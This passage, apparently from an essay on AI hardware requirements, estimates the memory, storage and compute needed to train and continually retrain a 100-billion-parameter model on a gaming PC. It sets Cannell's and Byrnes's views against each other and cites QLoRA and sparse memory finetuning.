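| Activations for 4,096 tokens of text | Not applicable | About 110 GB |

Running the same model at four bits per parameter takes about 50 GB. Training it takes roughly 34 times as much memory, about 1.7 TB, which would fill 22 H100s. Storing only the input to each layer and recalculating the other activations would cut activation memory to about 7 GB but require roughly a third more arithmetic. Training would still need the other 1.6 TB.

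A solid-state drive could hold all of this, and waiting for the drive slows training much less than it slows running, because the program can process many tokens for each set of parameters it reads. Suppose it passes 100,000 tokens through the model one layer at a time, then adjusts each layer as soon as its gradients are ready. It would read and write about 3 TB per round, which takes five minutes at 10 GB per second. The arithmetic, at about six operations per parameter per token, would take an RTX 4090 twelve minutes.

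So the drive could keep up with the card, but the card would still be far too slow. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of this size should be trained on two trillion tokens, which would take 460 years. The program would also write more data than Samsung guarantees for an 8 TB drive after about 3,400 of the 20 million rounds. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists *MegaTrain* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single graphics chip. Methods like that can overcome the shortage of memory, but they don't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

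Stanford University's *Milestone* reports training an 80-billion-parameter, brain-inspired model for 24 hours on 192 H100s, at 45 per cent of the chips' rated speed. An RTX 4090 would need about six years to do the same work at that efficiency, and the run was only a proof of concept.

### Cannell's thousand graphics cards

Cannell reaches a different conclusion about memory because he considers a different kind of training. He has argued that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 graphics cards, needed for their memory rather than their arithmetic. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) gives figures for a brain-like network that learns at human speed.

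| Resource | Brain, by Cannell's estimate | One high-end chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per second | 10¹⁴ operations, or 10¹⁶ on chips that can't skip missing connections | 10¹⁵ | 10 at most |
| Memory accesses per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 100 |
| Storage | 10 TB | 100 GB | 100 |

These figures imply 100 chips. A thousand chips would hold 100 TB, or one byte for each of the brain's synapses. The extra data that the Adam optimizer stores during training could also account for most of the difference, since it would increase the memory needed for 10 TB of 16-bit parameters eightfold, to 80 TB.

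Ordinary language models avoid the problem by training on many pieces of text at once. Cannell estimates that GPT-4's training took 10²⁵ operations but only 10²² memory accesses, so each number fetched from memory was used in about a thousand operations. A single mind living a single life can't learn this way, because what it experiences next depends on what it has just done. Cannell assumes 32 years of learning, which comes to 10²³ memory accesses. An RTX 4090 would need 3,200 years to make that many, even if it could hold the whole network. A single drive reading 10 GB per second would need 320,000 years, at one byte per access.

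He estimates that the equivalent training on graphics chips would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. His thousand chips could do that in 12 days to three years, so his view rules out a gaming PC but not a modest data centre. Byrnes disagrees, as he does about running, mainly because he thinks a well-designed program wouldn't need as much memory as a brain.

### Learning while running

An AI that never has to learn anything lasting can rely on parameters that someone else has trained. It could sit the Putnam exam or pass Turing's test without changing any of them. A year of office work would involve learning on the job, which Byrnes considers "absolutely critical for real AGI". He acknowledges the alternative view that people work out unfamiliar tasks mostly by using better stored knowledge. If so, a model with fixed parameters and good notes might be able to do much of that work.

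If the AI has to learn continuously, every step demands more of the hardware. Cannell points out that a learning synapse has to be read, used and written back, which roughly doubles the memory traffic. On a drive the slowdown can be much worse, because small scattered writes are slow. Byrnes expects far less writing, since he thinks the cortex changes only where something was surprising or confusing.

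The AI could also save up its experiences and learn from them in batches. Cannell suggests in the discussion below his 2023 post that the brain does something similar during sleep, replaying recent events in what are effectively short training runs. Someone who took in three tokens per second for 16 hours would collect about 170,000 tokens. An RTX 4090 could train the 100-billion-parameter model on them in about 20 minutes, with the data stored on a drive. Mixing in nine times as much old material, to keep the model from forgetting it, would raise this to three and a half hours. A gaming PC could therefore retrain the model every night, even though it could never train it from scratch.

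Updating only part of the model requires even less hardware. In *QLoRA* (2023), Tim Dettmers and colleagues kept the original parameters fixed at four bits each and trained a small set of added ones. This let them adapt a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB graphics card.

Forgetting is the harder problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a language model and then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when they adjusted all its parameters, and by 71 per cent when they trained only a small set of added parameters, as in QLoRA. They also tried a model with a large table of memory slots, changing only the slots most specific to each new fact. This model learned the facts equally well, and its score fell by 11 per cent. Its table would also be suited to storage on a drive, because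 most of it stays untouched. But learning isolated facts is much easier than learning a job, and losing a tenth of its general knowledge with each batch of facts would soon add up.

Learning also increases the storage needed to run many copies. A thousand identical copies of the 100-billion-parameter model can share one 50 GB set of parameters. If each copy learns from its own work and adjusts all its parameters, they need a thousand sets, or 50 TB, and can no longer share what the program reads from a drive. If each copy changes only a billion added parameters, at two bytes each, the extra storage is 2 TB. Each copy also needs working memory, even if it learns nothing. In Cannell's example, a model needs 1 TB to keep track of its current task, so a thousand copies would need 1,000 TB unless they could share some of it. He expects the cost of memory to lead to many copies of a few minds,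 with much less variety than a human population has.
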